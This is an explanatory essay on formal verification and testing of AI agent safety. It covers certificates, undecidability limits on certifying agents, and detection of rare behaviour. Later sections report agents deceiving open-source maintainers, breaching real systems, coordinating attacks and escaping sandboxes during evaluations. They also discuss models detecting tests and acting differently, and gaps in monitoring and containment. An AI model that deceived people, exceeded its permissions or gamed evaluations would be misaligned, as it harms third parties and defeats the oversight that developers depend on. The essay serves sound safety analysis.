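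The condition "the machine is in *ok*" is true at the start and false in *bad*, but it fails the third requirement. If the machine were in *ok* and the counter were at 7, the program would press left and the machine might slip. The counter never reaches 7, but the condition doesn't rule that out. The stronger condition "the machine is in *ok* and the counter is even" meets all three requirements. When the counter is even, the program presses right, the machine stays in *ok*, and adding 2 keeps the counter even.

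Finding a suitable stronger condition is usually the hard part. The proof here takes a few lines, whereas a procedure that goes through the states one by one, like the one that found the platform robot's safe set, would never finish because the counter has infinitely many possible values.

The designer needs to know which button slips, but not the slip probability p, because p doesn't appear in the proof. If somebody has crossed the wires, the proof is still valid for the machine as described, but the real machine is certain to end up in *bad*.

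### Certificates for continuous states and random events

When the state is a position or a speed, a designer can describe the invariant with a function called a barrier certificate. The function is at most zero in every starting state and positive in every bad state, and no step changes it from at most zero to positive.

For example, suppose a cart runs on a track that ends 6 metres from the centre on either side. At each step, the controller reduces the cart's distance from the centre by a tenth, and then the wind pushes the cart by up to half a metre. The cart starts within 1 metre of the centre. If x is the cart's position relative to the centre, the function B(x) = |x| − 5 is a barrier certificate, because a cart at most 5 metres from the centre is at most 0.9 · 5 + 0.5 = 5 metres away after the next step. The function |x| − 4 doesn't work, because a cart 4 metres from the centre could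 be 4.1 metres away after the next step.

If very strong gusts are improbable but not impossible, no barrier certificate exists for the cart. A supermartingale certificate can still prove an upper bound on the probability of failure. It is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in bad states, and doesn't increase on average from one step to the next. The probability of ever reaching a bad state is at most V's starting value.

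Take the version of the three-state machine in which the better button leads to *haven* in nine exits out of ten and to *bad* in the tenth. Let V be 0.1 in *start*, 0 in *haven* and 1 in *bad*. After one step from *start*, the average value of V is

(1 − p) · 0.1 + p · (0.9 · 0 + 0.1 · 1) = 0.1

so the average never rises above 0.1. If more than a tenth of all runs ended in *bad*, where V is 1, the average would have to be higher than that. The certificate works for every p, so the designer only needs to know how the exits divide between *haven* and *bad*.

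No useful certificate of this kind exists for always pressing the slippery button on the two-button machine. If v is the value in *ok*, the average after one step is at least (1 − p)v + p. This exceeds v unless v is at least 1, so the method can only show that the probability of failure is at most 1.

*Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates* (Abate, Contro et al., 2026) studies a more general kind of certificate that works for every LTL formula. The certificate combines a function that must fall on average in certain states with a "supporting invariant", a set that contains the start and that no step leaves. For G ¬bad, the guarantee comes entirely from the invariant, which has to exclude violations. A violation is permanent, so after one the function would have to keep falling forever, which is impossible for a function that can't go below zero.

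Abate and colleagues prove that, with suitable rewards, reinforcement learning computes such a function as a by-product. If a policy meets the formula with probability 1 and some technical conditions hold, the function is a constant minus the policy's expected discounted reward. The theorem takes the supporting invariant as given, but for G ¬bad the invariant is the part that matters, and somebody still has to find it. They tested the theorem on a finite grid world and computed the expected rewards by solving equations, so the tests confirm the theory but don't show whether a learned estimate would pass the check.

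### Letting a neural network propose the certificate

A neural network that steers a car or a drone is too complicated for anyone to guess a certificate by hand, so researchers train a second network to serve as the certificate. A learner fits this network to sampled states, and a checker searches all the states for one where the conditions fail. If the checker finds one, the learner adds it to the training data and tries again. If the checker proves there is none, the proof is complete. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) calls the result a neural proof.

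Nobody has to trust the network that proposes the certificate, because a bad proposal fails the check. But the checker has to cover all the states between the samples too. It can do this with a grid and a limit on how fast the relevant quantities can change. If the conditions hold at every grid point with a margin of 0.05, and the quantities change by at most 10 per unit of distance, then 100 grid points per unit are enough in each direction. That makes 10,000 points for two variables that each range from 0 to 1, and a trillion for six. A checker can use a coarser grid where the margin is large, but the number of points still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and even a small camera image of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 variables.

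According to Abate and colleagues, existing methods for finding supermartingale certificates don't scale well to large or continuous state spaces. *Training with Hard Constraints* (2026) calls it an open challenge to make a neural certificate satisfy its conditions everywhere. Its method for continuously changing systems with random noise includes the required bounds in training, and can train a controller and a certificate together.

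The same paper offers a more scalable method that trains the certificate on random samples, but it gives only a PAC guarantee, which is much weaker. If 3,000 new random states pass the check, the conditions fail in at most about 0.1 percent of states, at 95 percent confidence, but the route to a bad state could run through those states. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) studies checking the certificate while the system is running. This has a similar limitation, because a monitor checks only the states that the system visits.

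### The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes applying this approach to AI systems in general. It defines a Guaranteed Safe AI system as one with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes how the system and its environment may develop, the safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and the verifier establishes that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee can be a proof or a reliable upper limit on the probability of a violation.

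For the two-button machine, the world model is a table in which only the left button can slip, the specification is G ¬bad, and the verifier is a program that checks the three requirements for an inductive invariant.

Dickson (2024) objects in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the physical world. When the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers had used a verification tool to show that the software's own bugs would not make it fail. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or that a short circuit wouldn't stop the computer. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and an analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20 percent of the risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50 to about 40 percent.

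Safety is even harder to prove for the dangers that worry AI researchers most. Dickson argues that proving a DNA sequence can't harm anyone would require simulating the human body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells. The proof would also require detailed measurements of the body's initial state. Researchers who mapped a millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes of data, so mapping a whole brain at that resolution would produce more than a million petabytes.

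A reader replied under the post that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesizer can produce certain known pathogens. A program can compare a requested sequence with a list, and proving that the comparison works doesn't require a model of the body. This is a good but partial answer, because someone still has to make sure the list contains every dangerous sequence. If one is missing, the proof only shows that the program meets a requirement that wrongly labels that sequence as safe.

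Dickson also says most proponents believe that proofs can reduce the failure rate to zero. The definition by Dalrymple and colleagues is weaker, because it allows for a small probability of failure. They also write that the world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the use of the system require, and that where feasible it should be conservative, meaning that it allows for more than can really happen.

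In the cart example, the proof assumed that the wind pushes the cart by at most 0.5 metres per step. If the real limit is 0.3 metres, the model is inaccurate but the proof still applies, because every real step is also a possible step in the model. A more cautious limit of 0.7 metres would make it impossible to prove safety, because a steady wind of that strength would push the cart past the end of the track. The designer therefore has to claim that the limit is below 0.6 metres, and only measurements of the wind or knowledge of where the cart stands can support that claim.

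Conservative models thus convincingly answer the objection that no model is exact. They don't show how anyone can know that a model includes everything relevant, which is the same problem that the designer of a shield faces. If the designer is 99 percent sure that the wind stays within the limit, the proof supports at most 99 percent confidence that the cart is safe. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who describes himself as liking formal verification, complains in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that many papers on the subject claim substantially too much.

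### Missing information and impossible computations

The 2021 learning theorems differ from older results about undecidable problems, though the two are easy to confuse. In the learning theorems, the learner lacks information about the environment. A faster computer doesn't help, because the data are the same whichever button is slippery.

Undecidability limits what a verifier can determine even when it has the complete program and unlimited time. In the 1930s, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell correctly, for every program, whether the program will ever stop. Henry Rice later extended this to every non-trivial property of what programs compute. For any such property, an algorithm that always gives an answer will be wrong about some programs.

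*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens a safe if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. Goldbach's conjecture is that no such number exists, but nobody has proved it. "The safe never opens" is an invariance property, and proving it would require proving the conjecture, even though the program is short and easy to read. Pérez-Acle calls this kind of obstacle "computational, not informational".

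The two-button machine is the opposite case. Once the designer knows which button is slippery, it is very easy to prove that pressing the other one is safe, but the designer cannot find out which button is slippery by computation.

### Programs that outwit their checkers

Several preprints from 2026 apply undecidability and related results to AI safety. Pérez-Acle considers a gatekeeper that reviews programs written by an AI agent and approves a program only if it finds evidence that a machine can check. The gatekeeper's rulebook is sound if following it never leads the gatekeeper to approve an unsafe program. For every sound rulebook, there is a safe program that the gatekeeper never approves.

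The proof constructs a program that searches for evidence that would lead the rulebook to approve that same program, and opens the safe if it finds any. If such evidence existed, the program would be unsafe and the rulebook wouldn't be sound. Since the rulebook is sound, no such evidence exists, so the program searches forever and is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook's checking code.

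Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, use the same idea for agents made up of a language model and a computer on which it can run programs. For every method of certifying agents, they construct an agent that keeps making a harmless request until it finds that the method has certified it, and then runs a dangerous program. A correct method never certifies this agent, so the agent stays harmless.

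Anyone who trusts the certification method can follow this argument, conclude that the agent is safe, and add it to the list of certified agents. The extended method then misses another safe agent. The theorem rules out a single correct method that covers every safe agent. Franco and Gershenson state that safe agents may still be possible to build, although the paper's title suggests a stronger result.

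Real computers have limited memory and real programs have time limits, which makes safety decidable in principle. If a program may run for at most T steps, a checker can determine whether it is safe by running it for T steps. Pérez-Acle shows that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. Franco and Gershenson prove a related result for agents that remember a limited number of entries. A checker that can only observe the agent's responses may have to try every possible state of the memory. For a memory of 20 decimal digits, that is about 10^20 cases, which would take about 3,000 years at a billion cases per second. Reading the agent's code may help in a given case, but under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no method is fast in all cases.

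These are worst-case results. Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs for a simple machine, of which 1.6 percent were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the longest in the test, a trial run of 8 steps missed 30 percent, one of 16 steps missed 2.9 percent, and one of 32 steps missed 0.2 percent. Trial runs of at least 128 steps missed none at any program length. In a separate test of all 483,641 programs with up to four instructions, methods that classify a program only on conclusive evidence could label 98.2 percent as safe or unsafe, and were never wrong. None of these programs was designed to deceive, so the figures don't apply to programs from an agent that might try to.

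Franco and Gershenson also prove that safe agents can form an unsafe system. In their example, one agent sends a number and does nothing else, while the other runs a dangerous program if it receives that number. Each is safe alone. A conservative model would have exposed the second agent, because the proof would have had to cover every message it might receive. But a conservative model doesn't solve the whole problem, because two agents can each run half of a dangerous computation when neither half is dangerous by itself.

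### Systems that change themselves, and complex behaviour

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) also considers systems that rewrite their own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can check any one fixed finite system. Under certain conditions, however, no algorithm can tell for every program whether the next modification will preserve its status as safe or unsafe. The preprint's conclusion is that a developer can certify lasting safety only for a system that has stopped changing what it computes.

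The theorem doesn't support this conclusion, as a counterexample shows. Suppose a program is safe if it returns a number for every input. Each modification produces a new version that runs the old one and adds 1 to its answer, but hangs if the old answer was 0. These modifications meet the theorem's conditions, so no algorithm can predict their effect on every program. But a program that always returns 1 becomes one that always returns 2, then 3, and so on. It stays safe through every change because "returns the same positive number for every input" is an inductive invariant.

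A developer could let a system install a new version only after a fixed checker has verified a proof that the version is safe. Gumbau Mezquita regards such restrictions as a sacrifice of generality, which is fair, because the system has to give up any improvement it can't prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that only another general AI could supervise a general AI, so each supervisor would need its own supervisor. But checking a proof is much easier than finding one, so the checker can be a small program that people have verified by other means.

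Hasan (2026), in the preprint *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, makes a different argument, based on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity, while a string of a million random digits almost certainly has high complexity. In Hasan's argument, a string x records one input to an AI system, the system's output, and the policy the output has to follow.

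Hasan's preprint correctly shows that, for large enough n, a given sound proof system can't prove any statement of the form "x complies with the policy and has a complexity above n". If it could, a short program could search through all proofs until it found one of such a statement, then print that x, so x would have low complexity after all. Hasan then concludes that no verifier can certify all compliant cases above a certain complexity.

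That doesn't follow, because a verifier only has to prove that x complies with the policy, not anything about the complexity of x, which is what causes the difficulty. If the policy limits a robot's speed to 10 km/h, a verifier can compare the chosen speed with 10, however complex the accompanying camera image is. If the preprint's conclusion were true, its proposed solution of attaching a proof of compliance to each case would also be impossible, since some compliant cases would have no proof.

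### What a restricted system can prove

All four of these papers are preprints. Even where their theorems are right, they don't rule out proving that a particular system is safe. The theorems show that every method fails to recognize some safe program as safe, but a developer usually needs a proof for only one program, and can write that program to make the proof easy to find.

Pérez-Acle lists several mechanisms that already work like this. The Linux operating system lets users add small programs to its core, using a technology called eBPF, but only if a verifier can prove them safe. The verifier also rejects some safe programs, which programmers then have to rewrite. In proof-carrying code, every program has to come with a proof that the recipient can check. The Ethereum network, on which people run financial programs, limits how much computation each transaction can use.

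Such restrictions on how programs are written remove the computational obstacle, but they don't supply missing information about the environment, such as which button is slippery. The most useful proofs are therefore about parts of a system that people have built and whose workings they can look up.

Ordinary program code is the clearest case, because its text determines what it does if the compiler and hardware work correctly. Neural networks are harder because nobody has written down the algorithm they follow. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracted a Python program for addition from a network trained to add numbers. The researchers then proved that this program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. Tegmark calls this a toy example. The proof applies to the extracted program, so a user would have to run that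 program instead of the network. Most tasks that people give to language models also lack the exact specification that addition has.

Permissions make it possible to prove properties of an agent without understanding its network. The agent described earlier needs the user's confirmation to send money to anyone outside the user's family, but it could avoid the rule by adding a stranger to the list of family members. If its account doesn't have permission to change the list, then "every name on the list comes from the user" is an inductive invariant, because no command the agent can give affects it. The proof holds whatever commands the language model produces, so it remains valid after retraining and even if an attacker takes control of the model.

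This proof works only if the model includes every way of changing the list, such as a password reset or a second agent with wider permissions. An engineer can look for these by inspecting the software and its settings, although it is easy to overlook one in a large organisation.

Restricting permissions also avoids a weakness of lists of approved programs. Franco and Gershenson point out that if such a list includes an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, the agent can give it a dangerous program as data. But if the computer has no network connection, no program the interpreter runs can send a file over a network, so nobody has to recognise which programs are dangerous.

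Hardware limits need both proof and physical checks. The reader who replied to Dickson mentions proposals for AI chips that stop working outside a certain area, after a set time, or on a remote command. Engineers could prove from the circuit design that the chip's logic does this. They would need inspection and testing to find out whether the factory built the chip as designed, whether a transistor is defective, and whether somebody has tampered with it. A design that cuts the power when it stops receiving a signal would at least make many faults harmless.

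The effects of an agent's messages on people are much harder to model. Franco and Gershenson compare a chatbot that persuades someone to commit a crime with an agent that passes a dangerous program to an interpreter. A developer can prove that an agent writes only to approved addresses, but proving what the recipients will do would require a world model that includes them.

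## What tests and incidents show about current AI agents

Nobody has proved that a language-model agent will never cause serious harm, so developers judge these agents mainly by how they behave in tests and in use. Much of that behaviour comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, people or automated graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The 2021 impossibility theorems are about learners in a much simpler setting.

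### How far the theorems carry over

In the theorems, the learner has a finite list of states and knows which ones are bad. An agent's state includes all the text it has read, the files on its computer and whatever is happening on the machines it can reach. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are 10^5000 different texts of 1,000 tokens, so an agent almost never meets the same state twice. Methods that visit every state and action hundreds of times can't work with this many states.

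Most kinds of harm also lack labels, so training uses graders instead. Training then rewards any harmful shortcut that the grader doesn't detect, a problem developers call reward hacking.

The environment also changes, partly because people and other agents react to what the agent does. The developer changes the agent too, and with each round of training, tests of earlier versions become weaker evidence about the current one.

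A language model starts with far more knowledge than the learner in the theorems, which doesn't know which button is slippery. It has read many descriptions of accidents, so it doesn't have to delete someone's files to learn that this does damage. If such knowledge identifies the slippery button 99 times out of 100, the model can avoid it that often without pressing any buttons to find out. This doesn't contradict the theorems, which concern guarantees for every possible environment.

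Models also generalise from their training, so a few thousand examples of careful behaviour can affect what a model does in situations the examples don't cover. But the developer can't predict where this will stop working, and bad behaviour can generalise in the same way.

The way a model picks its words also makes it hard to guarantee that an agent will never issue a dangerous command. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the standard formula never produces exactly zero. If the agent samples tokens from these probabilities, every dangerous command it could type has some chance of appearing. Because the model reads only a limited amount of text at a time, that chance stays above a fixed minimum. An agent that runs forever with such a command always available will therefore eventually issue it, with probability 1.

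This may not matter in practice. A command of 20 tokens, each with a probability of one in a thousand, has a probability of 10^−60. Developers can also exclude the least probable tokens from sampling. Still, a strict invariance property needs support outside the model's training, such as denying the agent a permission.

### Ten runs out of 122

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of these runs took unsanctioned action on the live internet against real people and organisations. The worst of these actions was an attempt to get malicious code accepted by an open-source project, during which the agent deceived people to win their approval. A human maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

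AISI counted 19 such actions. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 17 from Anthropic's Mythos 5, so the other nine runs were all of Mythos 5. If the runs are independent, the last column of the table gives the highest rate per run that is consistent with the results at 95 percent confidence.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
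| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 13% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 6.6% |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 14% |

If all 122 runs had been clean, the 3/n rule would have put the upper limit at about 2.4 percent per run. An agent with that rate has a 91 percent chance of at least one run that isn't clean in the next 100. An agent with one such run in 1,000 would pass a test of 122 runs 89 percent of the time. The five other models had only clean runs, but with about nine runs each, the upper limit for each model is around 28 percent.

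But the runs were not independent. One agent left public messages and reusable accounts that later agents found and used, and a single agent took most of the 19 actions in one sustained effort. The 21 percent for Mythos 5 is therefore a poor estimate of how often the model would do this in fresh runs, even under the same conditions.

The test conditions were also more permissive than those of public use, because AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task look impossible by permitted means, but agents also went beyond what was permitted in runs where the instructions were correct. AISI says it can't yet tell how likely such behaviour is in other settings.

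Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people or misuse the internet connection. AISI says such instructions hadn't clearly been necessary for models with alignment training, which is meant to make a model act as its developers intend. The evaluators had relied on that training to generalise, and in these runs it didn't. AISI had also accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models, and admits it didn't revisit that decision quickly enough as capabilities advanced.

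### Estimating what is too rare to sample

Counting failures in n tests can't establish that the failure rate is far below 1/n. Some researchers have tried to establish lower rates by using information that a simple count ignores.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested methods for estimating how often small language models choose a particular token when the input comes from a known distribution. The true probabilities, which they measured with about four billion samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They gave each estimation method only 65,536 samples. If a token has a probability of one in ten million, the chance that a model chooses it even once in 65,536 random inputs is less than 1 percent.

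One type of method, importance sampling, looks for inputs that make the token more probable and then corrects for how unusual they are. If the search makes some kind of input 1,000 times as common as it really is, each hit from that kind of input counts as a thousandth of a hit. The other type fits a simple statistical distribution to values inside the model and calculates the probability from the distribution's tail. Both did better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best.

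Importance sampling gives too low an estimate if the search misses the inputs that matter, and the fitted tail can have the wrong shape. The models in these tests had at most four layers. The methods also need an exact description of the input distribution, which nobody has for an agent's future tasks.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) predict how a model will behave when it receives many more prompts than its developer tested. A prompt that produced a harmless answer may still have had a small chance of producing a harmful one. They estimate this chance for each test prompt and study how the largest values grow with the number of prompts.

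Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has a 10^−9 chance of producing a harmful answer, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 10^−6 chance. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts should then have a 10^−4 chance, and the riskiest of a million about a 1.7 percent chance.

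Jones and colleagues made forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many prompts as they had used to fit the trend. In their tests on misuse, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the measured risk. That is accurate enough to warn a developer before a large release, provided the trend continues beyond the data and users' prompts resemble the test prompts. The method also depends on danger that builds up gradually. If only one exact phrase triggers the harmful behaviour, the other prompts may give no sign of it.

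### Two agents with the same test results

An agent's behaviour may also depend on signs that it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, studies what testers can conclude about such an agent. In this paper, a hypothesis about an agent's alignment determines how the agent would behave in every possible interaction. The theorem makes three assumptions:

- Testers observe the agent in only a finite set of interactions.
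- The agent's behaviour may depend on something it observes that is correlated with being tested.
- Two different hypotheses predict the same behaviour in all the tested interactions and different behaviour in some others.

Both hypotheses then predict the same distribution of test results, so no test based on behaviour alone can show which is true.

The proof is short because the third assumption already contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't need the second assumption, since the two hypotheses could differ in any untested interaction. How much the result matters for a particular agent depends on how plausible the less favourable hypothesis is, and the theorem doesn't determine that. Santos-Grueiro presents the result as a conditional limitation and doesn't claim that testing is useless.

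To illustrate the problem, Santos-Grueiro simulated two agents crossing a bridge over lava. The bridge has guardrails in all the tests but in only half of the cases in real use. One agent always avoids the lava, while the other takes a risky shortcut when the guardrails are missing. Santos-Grueiro ran 100,000 episodes for each agent under each set of conditions.

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
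|---|---|---|
| Always avoids the lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

Eight failures in 100,000 episodes would normally imply, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about 0.014 percent. The second agent's failure rate in use is more than 3,000 times that limit.

This differs from the problem in the 2021 proofs. A slippery button can slip at any press, so a tester who keeps pressing it will eventually see it slip. But a billion more episodes with guardrails would reveal nothing about the shortcut, whereas five episodes under the conditions of real use would include at least one failure 96 percent of the time. Changing the test conditions would therefore help more than running a longer test, although an agent could also misbehave only in conditions that are both rare and untested.

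To show that a language model can behave like the second agent, Santos-Grueiro trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B, on about 1,500 examples to answer with the label REFUSE if its instructions mentioned an evaluation and COMPLY if they mentioned deployment. The model then chose the intended label for every new prompt that used the original wording.

With 2,880 reworded instructions, it did so in only 16 percent of cases. Santos-Grueiro interprets the drop of 84 percentage points as the share of cases in which the model switched policies. But the model gave neither label in 1,920 cases and chose the wrong one in only 501. It answered COMPLY just once. The model seems to have learned to react to particular phrases rather than to recognise tests more broadly.

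The experiment shows that a developer can easily build such a model on purpose. Santos-Grueiro also uses it to answer the objection that training favours simpler, consistent behaviour, but this answer is less convincing because the training rewarded the switch directly. It is still unknown how often ordinary training produces a similar switch.

### How well models recognise tests

An agent can't behave differently in tests unless something it observes is different. Santos-Grueiro uses information theory to derive a limit on how much its behavior can differ, but a simpler argument also gives a limit. Suppose someone sees everything the agent sees, half the time in tests and half the time in real use, and can correctly guess which it is at most 51 percent of the time. The probability of any action can then differ by at most 2 percentage points between tests and real use. The agent could still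 take a harmful action in one out of 50 real runs and never in tests.

Models can already do much better than 51 percent. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test. If we pick one test and one real interaction at random, Gemini 2.5 Pro gives the test the higher score 83 percent of the time, against 92 percent for the human baseline and 50 percent for guessing. Gemini's result means that at least 71 percent accuracy is possible on this material, so the limit on behavioural differences is no tighter than about 42 percentage points. Both humans and models did better on agent tasks than on chats. Developers have since released much more capable models.

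Recognising a test can also change what a model does. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's o3 to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The training cut the rate of such actions in their tests from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the model's written reasoning often included statements that it might be in a test, and further experiments showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Part of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use.

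The effect could also be the opposite, because an agent that thinks real people are characters in an exercise has less reason to avoid harming them. AISI hasn't established how far its agents believed they were in a fictional scenario, and describes the evidence as mixed.

Santos-Grueiro suggests looking at a model's internal computations, which may differ even when its behaviour is the same, but doesn't claim that current methods for interpreting them are good enough to give firm guarantees.

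### Limits crossed during testing and training

AISI's incident was one of at least two in 2026 in which agents crossed a limit that the people in charge had expected to hold. In July, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models and data. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* describes the attack as part of an attempt to complete a task. The agents were also supposed to work in isolation, but according to METR, an independent testing organisation, about 1,200 of them exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. Counting them as 1,200 independent trials would therefore greatly overstate the evidence.

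In the same month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, as Anadolu Agency reported. The agents had gone beyond practice targets to real ones. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that AISI and another testing organisation had found further attempts to compromise outside systems, some of them successful.

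Another OpenAI model gained limited internet access on 20 September, although its training environment was supposed to prevent this. OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

Failures can also appear during ordinary work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that employees using a model built for long tasks encountered new kinds of failure that the company's existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. According to the company, a persistent model has more opportunities to do something unwanted.

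Tests catch some problems before release. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it was more deceptive about its actions than its predecessor and more often acted without asking permission. The Wall Street Journal reported these reasons from an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems, and thezvi's blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes the article at length.

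These incidents don't show how often violations happen in ordinary use, because several occurred while agents were working on hacking tasks and the public accounts don't give the number of comparable runs that ended without trouble. But a single violation refutes a claim that something never happens. In terms of shields, the designers' models of these environments were missing a transition, such as a route to the internet or one from a practice target to a real company.

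### Safety cases before training continues

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. But a safety case that covers only deployment would come too late to prevent harm during training or testing.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation, ideally a full safety case, before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star" and concedes that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because each new level of capability brings unexpected complexity. On 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed safety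 cases among the processes the company had introduced. According to thezvi, full implementation would be far better than current practice but might still not be enough.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three groups of proposed safeguards: alignment training, containment and monitoring. Alignment training relies on learned behaviour. Developers would check the training tasks for flaws and adjust the graders to penalise attempts to exploit those flaws. This helps only with attempts the graders detect. Developers would also track how often models recognise tests, and set thresholds above which a run would not be allowed to continue.

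Containment is mostly ordinary engineering. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access. It uses sandboxes that restrict what a model can do, virtual machines that isolate its work from the underlying computer, and barriers that cut the whole computing cluster off from the internet. These measures don't depend on the model's goals or on whether it recognises a test, and engineers can inspect them or even prove parts of them correct. They can still contain mistakes, as the incident of 20 September showed. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models look for gaps, but as with other tests, finding none doesn't prove that none exist.

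Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a monitoring system in which classifiers examine a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. Both can misjudge a case, like any classifier that labels states as good or bad. The investigators also use the model's written reasoning, which only helps if the model writes down what it is about to do. The September guidelines recommend hiding this reasoning from the automated graders, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning might learn to leave out its real plans.

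Some parts of the monitoring, such as keeping transcripts in storage that nobody can alter, don't depend on learned behaviour. OpenAI has also built a control that stops a model's further output within 35 seconds of a command, according to IT之家, but a person or system has to give that command. In August, OpenAI's target was to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing. For likely violations of critical security boundaries, staff then had up to another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they were expected to pause the activity. An agent can do a lot in an hour, so this process can limit an incident but can't be relied on to prevent the first harmful action.

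OpenAI combines these layers so that one can fail without causing harm. But a model capable enough to find a gap in a sandbox may also be good at avoiding detection, so we can't assume that the layers fail independently, just as we can't with several versions of the same flight software.

During training, OpenAI relies heavily on containment because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It says that alignment and system-level controls become more important once employees and customers use the model for practical work. An assistant that reads a company's messages, edits its code and browses the web needs much of the access that the training environment blocks. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. But the September guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't apply to practical use, when the company depends most on what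 the model has learned.
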